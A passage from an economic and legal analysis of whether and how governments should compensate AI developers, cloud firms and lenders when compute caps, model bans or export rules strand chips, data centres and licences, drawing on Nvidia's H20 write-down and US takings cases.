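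Buildings and grid connections lose value slowly. An American project takes about two years from approval to first operation, and Phillips-Robins and his colleagues estimate that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt data centre $543 million, more than a doubling of electricity prices would. A company in a hurry might therefore pay well for another company's building that already has power. It would pay much less if the cap applied to the whole industry, because its own sites would have spare room. Ordinary cloud services could use some of the space, but they may not need the liquid cooling that AI chips require.

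### An illustrative cluster

Suppose a company has just built a cluster with $6.5 billion of chips and $3.5 billion of buildings and power equipment, and a cap idles 30% of it. The idle part cost $3.0 billion, and the company loses all of that if the cap takes effect immediately and the company can't resell or repurpose the idle part.

With notice, the company can keep earning until the cap takes effect. Suppose the discount rate is 10% and earnings decline by 35% a year for chips and 5% for buildings and power. Under the notice formula given earlier, two years' notice would then reduce the loss on chips to *e^(−0.9)*, or 41%, of what it would be without notice, and the loss on buildings and power to *e^(−0.3)*, or 74%.

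| Notice | Loss on chips | Loss on buildings and power | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.95 billion | $1.05 billion | $3.0 billion |
| 1 year | $1.24 billion | $0.90 billion | $2.1 billion |
| 2 years | $0.79 billion | $0.78 billion | $1.6 billion |
| 5 years | $0.21 billion | $0.50 billion | $0.7 billion |

Most of the loss comes from chips when a cut is sudden and from buildings when notice is long. A regulator could also time the cut for when the company was due to replace all its chips. The company would then buy 30% fewer new ones and lose mainly on the buildings.

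This is harder to do for a whole industry, because companies buy chips at different times and have recently bought far more of them. Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose 110% in the year to October 2026. If sales double every year, chips less than a year old make up half the value of all chips ever sold. A sudden cap during a boom would therefore strand mostly new equipment.

If the state paid for unrecovered cost, the amount would depend on the accounting life a company chose for its chips. After two years, a company that spreads the cost over six years would still carry the idle chips on its books at $1.3 billion. If their value had declined by 35% a year, they would be worth about $970 million, and the state would overpay by $330 million.

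An owner might also claim for lost profit, which could be much larger than the cost. Phillips-Robins and his colleagues value a 100-megawatt American data centre at roughly $10 billion over its life, after construction and operating costs. But they warn that their revenue estimates are much less certain than their cost estimates, and a small change in assumed rental prices would greatly change such a claim.

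### Other work, higher prices and longer lives

The table shows how the company's loss changes under different assumptions.

| Assumption | Loss with no notice | Loss with 2 years' notice |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | $3.0 billion | $1.6 billion |
| Idle chips earn 60% as much from permitted work | $1.2 billion | $0.6 billion |
| The company sells the idle chips for half their value | $2.0 billion | $1.2 billion |
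| The other 70% of the cluster earns 20% more | $1.6 billion | $0.8 billion |
| The other 70% of the cluster earns 50% more | Gain of $0.5 billion | Gain of $0.3 billion |
| Chips decline by 15% a year instead of 35% | $3.0 billion | $2.0 billion |

Apart from a large price rise, permitted work reduces the loss most in this table because it keeps both the chips and the building in use. The company could switch to such work if the cap covered only training, but moving many idle chips to running models would also lower what the rest of the cluster earns. Each 10% fall in those earnings would cost the company $0.7 billion if it happened immediately. Selling the chips abroad recovers less because the building stays behind, and a regulator worried about dangerous AI might forbid the sale.

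A cap on all compute would instead raise prices, because scarcity can make the remaining units more valuable, as it can with fishing quotas. The company breaks even if the 70% of its compute it can still use earns 43% more. But it might not keep that gain. If the government auctioned permits every year, companies would bid up the permit price until it absorbed most of the extra earnings. If the company had rented out its chips at a fixed price for several years, the customer would get the gain.

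Advance notice of a tighter cap is worth less to owners whose chips last longer. A regulator offering notice instead of money would therefore have a reason to argue that chips lose value quickly, and owners would have a reason to argue that they lose it slowly.

A temporary cap would cost less than these figures, but how much less would depend on whether the chips had arrived. Builders usually install chips last, so a company can postpone its largest expense if its unfinished site is delayed. This is partly why a one-year delay costs only about 5% of a data centre's lifetime value in the Carnegie model. A 100-megawatt site earns nearly $200 million a month when it first reaches full capacity, so shutting it for a year would cost up to $2.4 billion in revenue, less the savings on electricity, while its chips went out of date. Freezing new construction for a year would therefore harm owners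 much less than switching off the same capacity in working data centres.

### Who has agreed to pay for the compute?

Cloud companies own virtually all the compute used by OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing capacity. Epoch AI cites reports that OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, mostly under long-term contracts. If a cap idled rented chips, the contract would determine whether OpenAI had to keep paying for them or the cloud company lost the income. A state that compensated both companies in full would therefore pay for the same loss twice.

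Some contracts will outlast several generations of chips. Nvidia (2026) describes a planned campus in Ohio where OpenAI will take 20-year leases on nine data centres with about 4.25 gigawatts of computing equipment. The developer, SB Energy, expects to open the first in Nvidia's 2029 financial year, which begins in early 2028. Nvidia has guaranteed up to $105 billion of the rent and power payments. If a cap made the site useless to OpenAI and OpenAI stopped paying, Nvidia would owe some of the rent and SB Energy would lose much of the rest.

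Two years' notice does little for a company with a 20-year lease. If payments are fixed, 79% of the lease's cost, discounted at 10% a year, falls after the notice period, compared with 60% for a six-year contract. Nvidia has also committed $36 billion, typically over six years, to guarantee a customer for companies that rent out its chips. Its obligation shrinks when those companies find other customers, which would be harder under a cap.

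Nvidia's largest commitments are to its own suppliers. They rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October. Nvidia attributed the latest increase mainly to long contracts for memory chips, according to Tom's Hardware. About $272 billion of the October total falls due within 15 months, by January 2028. Even 15 months' notice of a cap might not let Nvidia use those orders, because its sales could fall as soon as the government announced the cap. A data centre owner that expects to switch off 30% of its chips in a year has little reason to buy more now.

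Lenders would bear part of the loss where companies have borrowed against their chips. In August 2023, for example, CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, announced a $2.3 billion loan facility secured on its Nvidia chips. Suppose the company in the example had borrowed $5 billion against its $6.5 billion of chips and repaid a third in two years. It would still owe $3.3 billion, but the chips, after declining by 35% a year, would be worth only $3.2 billion. If a cap then made 30% of them worthless, the lender could recover at most $2.3 billion by selling the rest. In August 2026 Nvidia signed preliminary agreements with investors who hope to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure, and said it might guarantee part of the future value of some projects' equipment. Such a guarantee would move some of this risk from the lender to Nvidia.

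### Banning a model

If a regulator banned a model instead of idling chips, its developer could run another model on the same chips. The developer could not recover the money it spent on rented computer time, electricity and staff to train the banned model. That model may have no other lawful use if the ban covers every way of offering it.

Anthropic reportedly spent about $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, and Epoch AI finds that most of it went to research and training, which implies more than $3.4 billion for those uses. That amount includes failed experiments and general research, which can inform a developer's next model, so not all of it should be counted as the cost of one model. If a ban covers only sales to the public, the developer may also be able to keep using the banned model privately, for instance to produce training data.

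Training cost is a poor measure of what a developer loses when regulators ban a model. Suppose a company spends $1 billion training a model that would earn $2 billion, after running costs, before a newer model replaced it. If the ban sends its customers to a rival, the company loses $2 billion. If most of them stay and use its previous model, which earns $1.2 billion, the company loses $800 million, less than it spent on training. Either way, it should not add the $1 billion to its claim, because the earnings were supposed to repay that cost.

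Models also go out of date faster than chips, so a short delay can destroy much of their value. If a model's earnings decline at a rate of 100% a year and the discount rate is 10%, one year's notice of a permanent ban cuts the loss to 33% of what it would be without notice. Regulators could rarely give that much notice, because a model dangerous enough to ban is also dangerous during the notice period. They could do more for developers by deciding before training begins, when developers can still avoid the cost, but some dangers become apparent only when a model is finished.

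### Nvidia's H20 chips

The US government has already caused Nvidia a large loss by withdrawing permission to sell an AI chip. Nvidia designed the chip, the H20, to be weak enough to export to China under earlier American rules. On 9 April 2025 the government told the company it would need a licence for each sale, and a few days later that the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia first expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on inventory and purchase commitments, according to Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*.

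Nvidia eventually took a write-down, or a reduction in the recorded value of its assets, of $4.5 billion. Nvidia (2025) reported that it had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the rule and could not ship another $2.5 billion. It expected to lose about $8 billion in sales the following quarter. The write-down and the lost sales can't be added into a single loss, because the write-down reflects what the chips cost Nvidia, while the lost sales include its profit.

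With four months' notice, Nvidia could probably have sold most of the stock. But Chinese companies would then have received the chips the government wanted to keep from them. The export rule is an extreme case of the problem with giving notice, because nearly all the harm would have happened before the rule took effect.

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told investors in May that the company could not sell or repurpose its stock of H20 chips (Fortune, 2025). By the end of July, Nvidia had sold about $650 million of them to a customer outside China, so it reversed $180 million, or 4%, of its $4.5 billion write-down (Nvidia, 2025). A state that had compensated Nvidia for the full write-down in May would have paid for some chips that Nvidia could still sell.

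Getting the permission back helped even less. In August 2025 the government granted some licences, after announcing that it would take 15% of the revenue. Nvidia estimated that it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the next quarter if political problems eased, according to Fortune (2025). It sold about $50 million. Its sales under the licences totalled about $60 million, according to Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* for the financial year to January 2026. VectorShift's summary attributes the missing orders to politics and stronger competition in China.

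The same thing happened with the H200, a more powerful chip. The US government licensed small exports to China from February 2026, subject to a 25% tariff, but the Chinese government restricted purchases. Nvidia wrote down another $400 million of inventory in the first half of its 2027 financial year. Strong demand elsewhere allowed it to absorb these losses, and its total revenue still rose by 65% in the year of the H20 write-down. In November 2026, Nvidia still assumed no sales of data-centre computing products to China in its forecast for the next quarter, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026).

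## Should holders of AI licences be compensated?

When the US government restricted exports of Nvidia's H20 chips, it withdrew a permission but let Nvidia keep the chips. If it had confiscated them, Nvidia would have had a much stronger legal claim. A tighter cap on AI could affect a company's licence, chips, trade secrets or model weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and American courts would probably treat each differently. They have not yet ruled on compute permits, so the best guide is their rulings on other products, including pesticides, cigarettes and rifle parts.

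### Refusing or withdrawing a licence

A licence gives its holder the weakest claim, because Congress can write into the statute that the licence is not property, as it did for sulphur dioxide allowances. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, also advise lawmakers to state when a developer's entitlement begins and to let licences lapse unless the developer renews them. They cite a 1972 case in which the Supreme Court held that a lecturer whose university did not renew his one-year contract had no right to a hearing, because his entitlement ended with the contract. By the same reasoning, a developer with a one-year licence could expect to keep it only for that year.

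According to Mark and Scher, a regulator would usually have to hold a hearing before ending a licence early, but could act at once in an emergency, as officials can when they seize diseased food. They add that the government might still owe something to a developer that had spent heavily on a model before the government restricted its release, though they do not analyse that claim.

TikTok made a claim of this kind in 2024, after Congress told its Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the app or face an American ban. Marien, in *TakeTok*, argues that the government would owe nothing even if a ban destroyed all the property's value. For him, the question is whether governments have long regulated for the same purpose and whether the company should have expected this kind of rule. He thinks both are true here, because the government has often restricted trade for national security and a forced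 sale is little more than an import ban.

The comparison with an import ban fits a foreign app better than it fits an American developer with American customers. But Marien also relies on older cases about harmful products made in the United States. In 1887, for example, the Supreme Court held that Kansas owed a brewer no compensation when it banned making and selling beer.

In June 2026 the US government came close to withdrawing a licence for an American model. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Marien thinks companies should expect rules like export controls. Anthropic could reply that the government had singled it out, since Lawfare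 noted that officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. That might help to show a taking, but it does not make a permission property, as the owners of *Fishermen's Finest* discovered.

Developers may have even less to sue over when the government only makes a request, because a company that agrees would find it hard to prove that the government had taken anything. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is apparently limited to a small set of American companies at the government's request, and calls the wider arrangement an involuntary licensing regime.

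### Taking chips or shares

During the Second World War the US government closed gold mines to direct resources to copper mining, and it took possession of coal mines where strikes had begun or seemed likely. Marien recounts that the Supreme Court found a taking in the coal case but not in the gold case. Closing a gold mine may have cost its owner more than a temporary seizure cost the owner of a coal mine, but the government took possession only of the coal mines.

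The same distinction could decide a claim over chips. Suppose a regulator wants to take 30% of the chips out of use in the cluster from the earlier example, which cost $10 billion, including $6.5 billion for chips. If it orders the owner to hand over the chips, it will probably owe their market value, about $1.95 billion if they are new. If it orders the owner to switch them off, a court would apply the *Penn Central* factors and would probably compare the loss with the value of the whole cluster. The owner would probably receive nothing, because a 30% loss is unlikely to be enough. Either order costs the owner about $3 billion, because part of the building also stands idle. The law therefore gives a government a financial reason to leave chips with their owners, even where collecting them would be safer.

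An order to destroy property lies between these two, and the courts have changed their minds about one such order. A bump stock is an attachment that lets a semi-automatic rifle fire almost as fast as a machine gun. After a gunman used bump stocks to kill 58 people in 2017, the government announced that an existing ban on machine guns covered the attachments, and gave owners 90 days to destroy or surrender them.

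Owners sued for compensation and lost in 2021. The Federal Circuit reasoned that the old statute and the agency's power to interpret it had always limited what the owners owned (Justia, *McCutchen v. United States*, 2021). One judge agreed with the result but not the reasoning. He thought the government owed nothing because it was using its power to protect the public (Fed Circuit Blog, 2021).

In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that bump stocks are not machine guns and struck down the rule, reviving the compensation claims. Smith (2026), in *The Modern Sportsman, LLC v. United States*, allowed the inventor's company, Slide Fire, to seek compensation for more than 85,000 destroyed devices. The company values them at $350 to $1,200 each, or roughly $30 million to $102 million. It can also claim the cost of destroying them, which the government would otherwise have paid. Slide Fire has not yet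 proved its case, and Prost (2026), in *Modern Sportsman, LLC v. US*, confirmed in August that claims were still pending.

These rulings suggest that claims for compensation depend heavily on when a chip law is passed. A company that bought chips before any law restricted their ownership could argue that a later order to destroy them took its property, whereas one that bought them under a licensing law would face the 2021 argument that its ownership was limited from the start. A legislature could therefore reduce future claims by passing the law early, even with a cap too high to affect anyone. If a regulator instead stretches an old statute to cover chips, a court may reject that reading after owners have destroyed their equipment.

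Shareholders have an even stronger claim to compensation. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the government take half the stock of the major AI companies through what he called a one-time tax. In *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms*, published on The Volokh Conspiracy, the law professor Ilya Somin considers this plain confiscation. He argues that taking only half is no defence, since the Supreme Court has found a taking where a law made a building's owner give up a small part of the roof for a cable box. He also thinks that calling the plan a tax does not help, because it aims to give the government control of the companies. He accepts that the government may restrict dangerous uses of AI.

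If the government refused a developer a licence and the developer's share price fell by half, shareholders would lose as much as they would under Sanders's plan. But the government would have acquired nothing. It would only have withheld a licence that the company could not get from anyone else. Stock differs from a licence because shareholders owned it before the government acted and need no permit to keep it.

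### Model weights and trade secrets

AI developers rely heavily on secrecy to protect their models. *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser, 2026) explains that copyright probably doesn't cover model weights, since a mathematical process produces them without a human author, and that patents cover only some AI inventions. Trade secret law protects weights as long as they stay secret.

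The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property. Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency data about its pesticides before it could sell them, and the agency wanted to use such data to approve competitors' products. The Court held that the agency had to pay for using data submitted while the statute promised secrecy. A company that knew the rules and submitted data without that promise could not reasonably expect the agency to keep it secret.

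A developer therefore has a better claim if the government publishes its weights than if it bans the model. Publication ends the trade secret and lets every rival use the weights, while a ban on public release still lets the developer use the model privately. A permanent ban on all uses would be harder for the government to defend. Slide Fire also claims that the bump-stock rule took ten patents, a copyright and a trademark by making them useless, and Smith let that claim proceed too. He held that patents are property under the Fifth Amendment, although a week later Musser regarded the question as unsettled. A developer could make the same argument about weights it is no longer allowed to use.

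A temporary ban would probably not count as a total loss. In 2002 the Supreme Court ruled against landowners who had been barred from building for 32 months, on the grounds that their land would become usable again. This reasoning fits land better than AI models. If a model's earnings decline at 100% a year, as in the earlier example, a 32-month ban destroys about 95% of its value.

Disclosure rules are more common than bans. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, an appeals court struck down an entire Massachusetts statute that forced tobacco companies to reveal their formulas, because it took their trade secrets. The two judges in the majority disagreed about the reasoning. One thought that publishing a secret destroys it completely and is therefore a taking without further inquiry. The other would apply that rule only to land, but found that the law failed the *Penn Central* test.

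xAI made a similar argument against California in December 2025, when it challenged a new state law requiring AI developers to publish summaries of their training data, including its sources and whether it contained personal information. In March 2026 a federal court refused to block the law because xAI had not shown that such general summaries would reveal any trade secret. xAI had appealed by June. *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (Hattingh, 2026) points out that OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries.

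Hattingh also doubts that a company in such a new industry could reasonably have expected no regulation. California can also argue that disclosure is a condition of doing business there, and that companies are free to stay out. He finds this argument less convincing for models released between 2022 and the date the law took effect, since their developers can no longer choose to stay out.

A licensing law could avoid some of these disputes by stating that regulators may publish what applicants submit. Musser suggests this but notes that some scholars think the government cannot lawfully require companies to give up property in exchange for a licence. His more useful suggestion is to create a way to claim compensation. Massachusetts did not provide one, and a court struck down its whole law. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court accepted a system that required companies to go through arbitration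 before going to court. A government that sets up arbitration may have to pay some claims, but it is much less likely to lose the power to regulate.

### Do the arguments against payment fit AI?

AI companies would find it hard to argue that a limit was unforeseeable. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said he agreed. Both companies can allow for the risk of a limit in anything they buy after that. But someone can support a coordinated slowdown without accepting an uncompensated cut, and neither man spoke for the cloud companies and lenders that paid for the equipment.

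Under Michelman's compromise for the brickmaker, compensation for earlier purchases would cover only the value that remained when the danger became obvious. If that happened in September 2026, a company that paid $100 million for chips two years earlier could claim at most about $50 million, assuming the chips lost value at 35% a year.

Official encouragement can weaken the argument that licence holders should have expected a cut. Span quotes a congressman who told holders of sulphur dioxide allowances that they had "every reason to rely" on the allowances, although the statute denied holders any property right. A government that presses companies to build data centres will find it similarly hard to make that argument.

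Chips age quickly, which is a better reason to give notice of cuts than to refuse all payment. Notice helps owners of buildings and companies with 20-year leases much less, and a regulator who discovers an urgent danger cannot give two years' notice.

Span argues that organised industries can protect themselves. That argument fits an industry-wide cap on compute, since a few rich companies would bear most of the cost. It fits the June 2026 order less well, because the government acted against one developer whose rivals had little reason to help. American Pelagic was in the same position when Congress excluded its ship.

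The argument that compensation encourages overbuilding applies strongly to AI, because a promise to pay for idle chips would have the same effect as the promise to pay for the fishing ship. Overbuilding could also make a cut more likely, if regulators tighten the cap because the industry's total capacity has become dangerous.

The argument that holders share in the benefit of a cut is weaker for AI than for fishing, because cutting a compute cap does not replenish a stock. Developers benefit from a lower risk of disaster, as everyone does, but most people get that benefit without giving anything up.

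### What refusing to pay could cost

A government that refuses to pay may meet more resistance. Courts were still dealing with claims about the 2018 bump-stock rule in 2026. Companies facing large losses might also send chips abroad or hide them, which would defeat the purpose of a cap. A promise of compensation could make a law easier to pass, although Span expects industries to fight harder at that stage over who gets free entitlements.

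Lenders would charge for the risk of an uncompensated cut. If they see a 5% chance each year of losing 30% of their money to a cut, they need about 1.5 percentage points of extra interest, or $75 million a year on a $5 billion loan. Kaplow would not object to this, because borrowers can see from the higher rate how risky their project is. The higher rate is harmful only if lenders fear arbitrary decisions as well as justified ones. Lawfare warned that a long ban on one leading model could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry.

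It is less clear whether refusing to pay makes a government act faster or slower. Officials may hesitate to ruin companies without compensating them, but a duty to compensate can weaken a rule. When Congress banned machine guns in 1986, it exempted those that people already lawfully owned, partly to avoid paying a large sum in compensation, according to Smith. An AI law written with the same concern might exempt every model already on the market, including the one that worried regulators most. Arbitration would let a regulator act immediately and settle the amount later, but the treasury would still need the money.

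Lenders and small customers have less influence over safety than developers do. A lender can at least charge more interest, but a small company that has built its product on someone else's model may lose access to the model overnight, as Anthropic's customers did in June 2026, and would probably have no claim. As Span notes, takings law normally excludes losses that merely follow from a taking. A licensing law could give such customers some protection by requiring developers to refund unused subscriptions. If the danger is low enough, it could also let existing customers keep using a model while they find another.

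### Rules between full payment and none

Suppose a regulator permanently lowers a cap on compute, forcing three companies to idle the same number of chips. Two are developers, one of which has broken its safety rules. Each developer paid $100 million at auction for permits that the regulator cancels, owns chips that lose $400 million in value, and gives up $300 million of profit it expected after recovering those costs. The third is a cloud company that rents out its chips. It has the same losses on chips and profit but has never owned a permit.

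| Rule | Developer in breach | Compliant developer | Cloud landlord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for all losses | $800 million | $800 million | $700 million |
| Pay only for hardware | $400 million | $400 million | $400 million |
| Refund only the auction price of permits | $100 million | $100 million | $0 |
| Pay for hardware and permits, but nothing after a breach | $0 | $500 million | $400 million |

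Compensating owners for hardware but not for expected profit avoids disputes over forecasts, and it covers the landlord. But it encourages overbuilding. The government could limit this by covering only chips bought before a stated date, or by charging owners a premium in proportion to the risk.

The case for refunding auction buyers depends on when the government promises the refund. Suppose a permit is worth $100 million if it survives, and has a one-in-five chance of cancellation. Without a refund, a company should bid $80 million. If the auction terms promise to return the price after a cancellation, it can bid $100 million. The government collects $20 million more at the auction and pays back $20 million on average, so it expects to lose nothing by making the promise. If it announces the refund only after the auction, companies get a windfall, because they had already lowered their bids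 to $80 million to account for the risk.

Companies that received permits for free would get no refund under this rule. Tullock's problem would arise again with a company that bought its permits from one of these recipients, because it paid the recipient and not the state.

Refusing compensation after a breach gives developers a reason to follow the rules, and few people would want taxpayers to compensate a company for a danger it created by breaking the rules. But a developer should not lose $500 million in compensation over a late report that had nothing to do with the cut. A regulator short of money would also be tempted to find breaches, so an independent body should decide each case after a hearing.

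Whether to compensate the landlord is more open to dispute if its tenant committed the breach. The landlord may have done nothing wrong, and paying it $400 million seems fair. But if landlords were always paid, a developer could put its chips in a separate company, rent them back, and have that company compensated even when the developer broke the rules. A reasonable rule might pay independent landlords that had checked their tenants' licences, minus any rent the tenant still owed.

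Permit auctions could finance these payments, so that the cost would fall on companies still using compute rather than on taxpayers. Whether the auctions would raise enough depends on demand. Suppose annual auctions raise $10 billion before the cap falls by a fifth. With the steeper of the two demand curves used earlier for fishing quotas, revenue would rise to $12.8 billion, and the increase would cover $2 billion of claims. With the flatter curve, revenue would fall to $8.8 billion, and the state would have to pay the claims from that smaller sum. A fund built up before the cut would be safer, but money in it could not be used for the dividends that Plan A promises to citizens.

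The most disputed claim would come from a compliant developer whose model turned out to be dangerous. The Kansas beer case suggests that the government could ban the model without paying. Michelman's example of the brickmaker, who had harmed nobody when he started work, suggests that it should pay something. The developer has a weaker claim than the brickmaker if it knew during training that the model might prove too dangerous to release. Its claim is stronger if a regulator tested and approved the model, because the approval encouraged the developer to spend more. Under a rule like the one Germany's constitutional court applied to reactor owners, the developer would recover what it spent on launching the model between the approval and the ban, but not the cost of training it.
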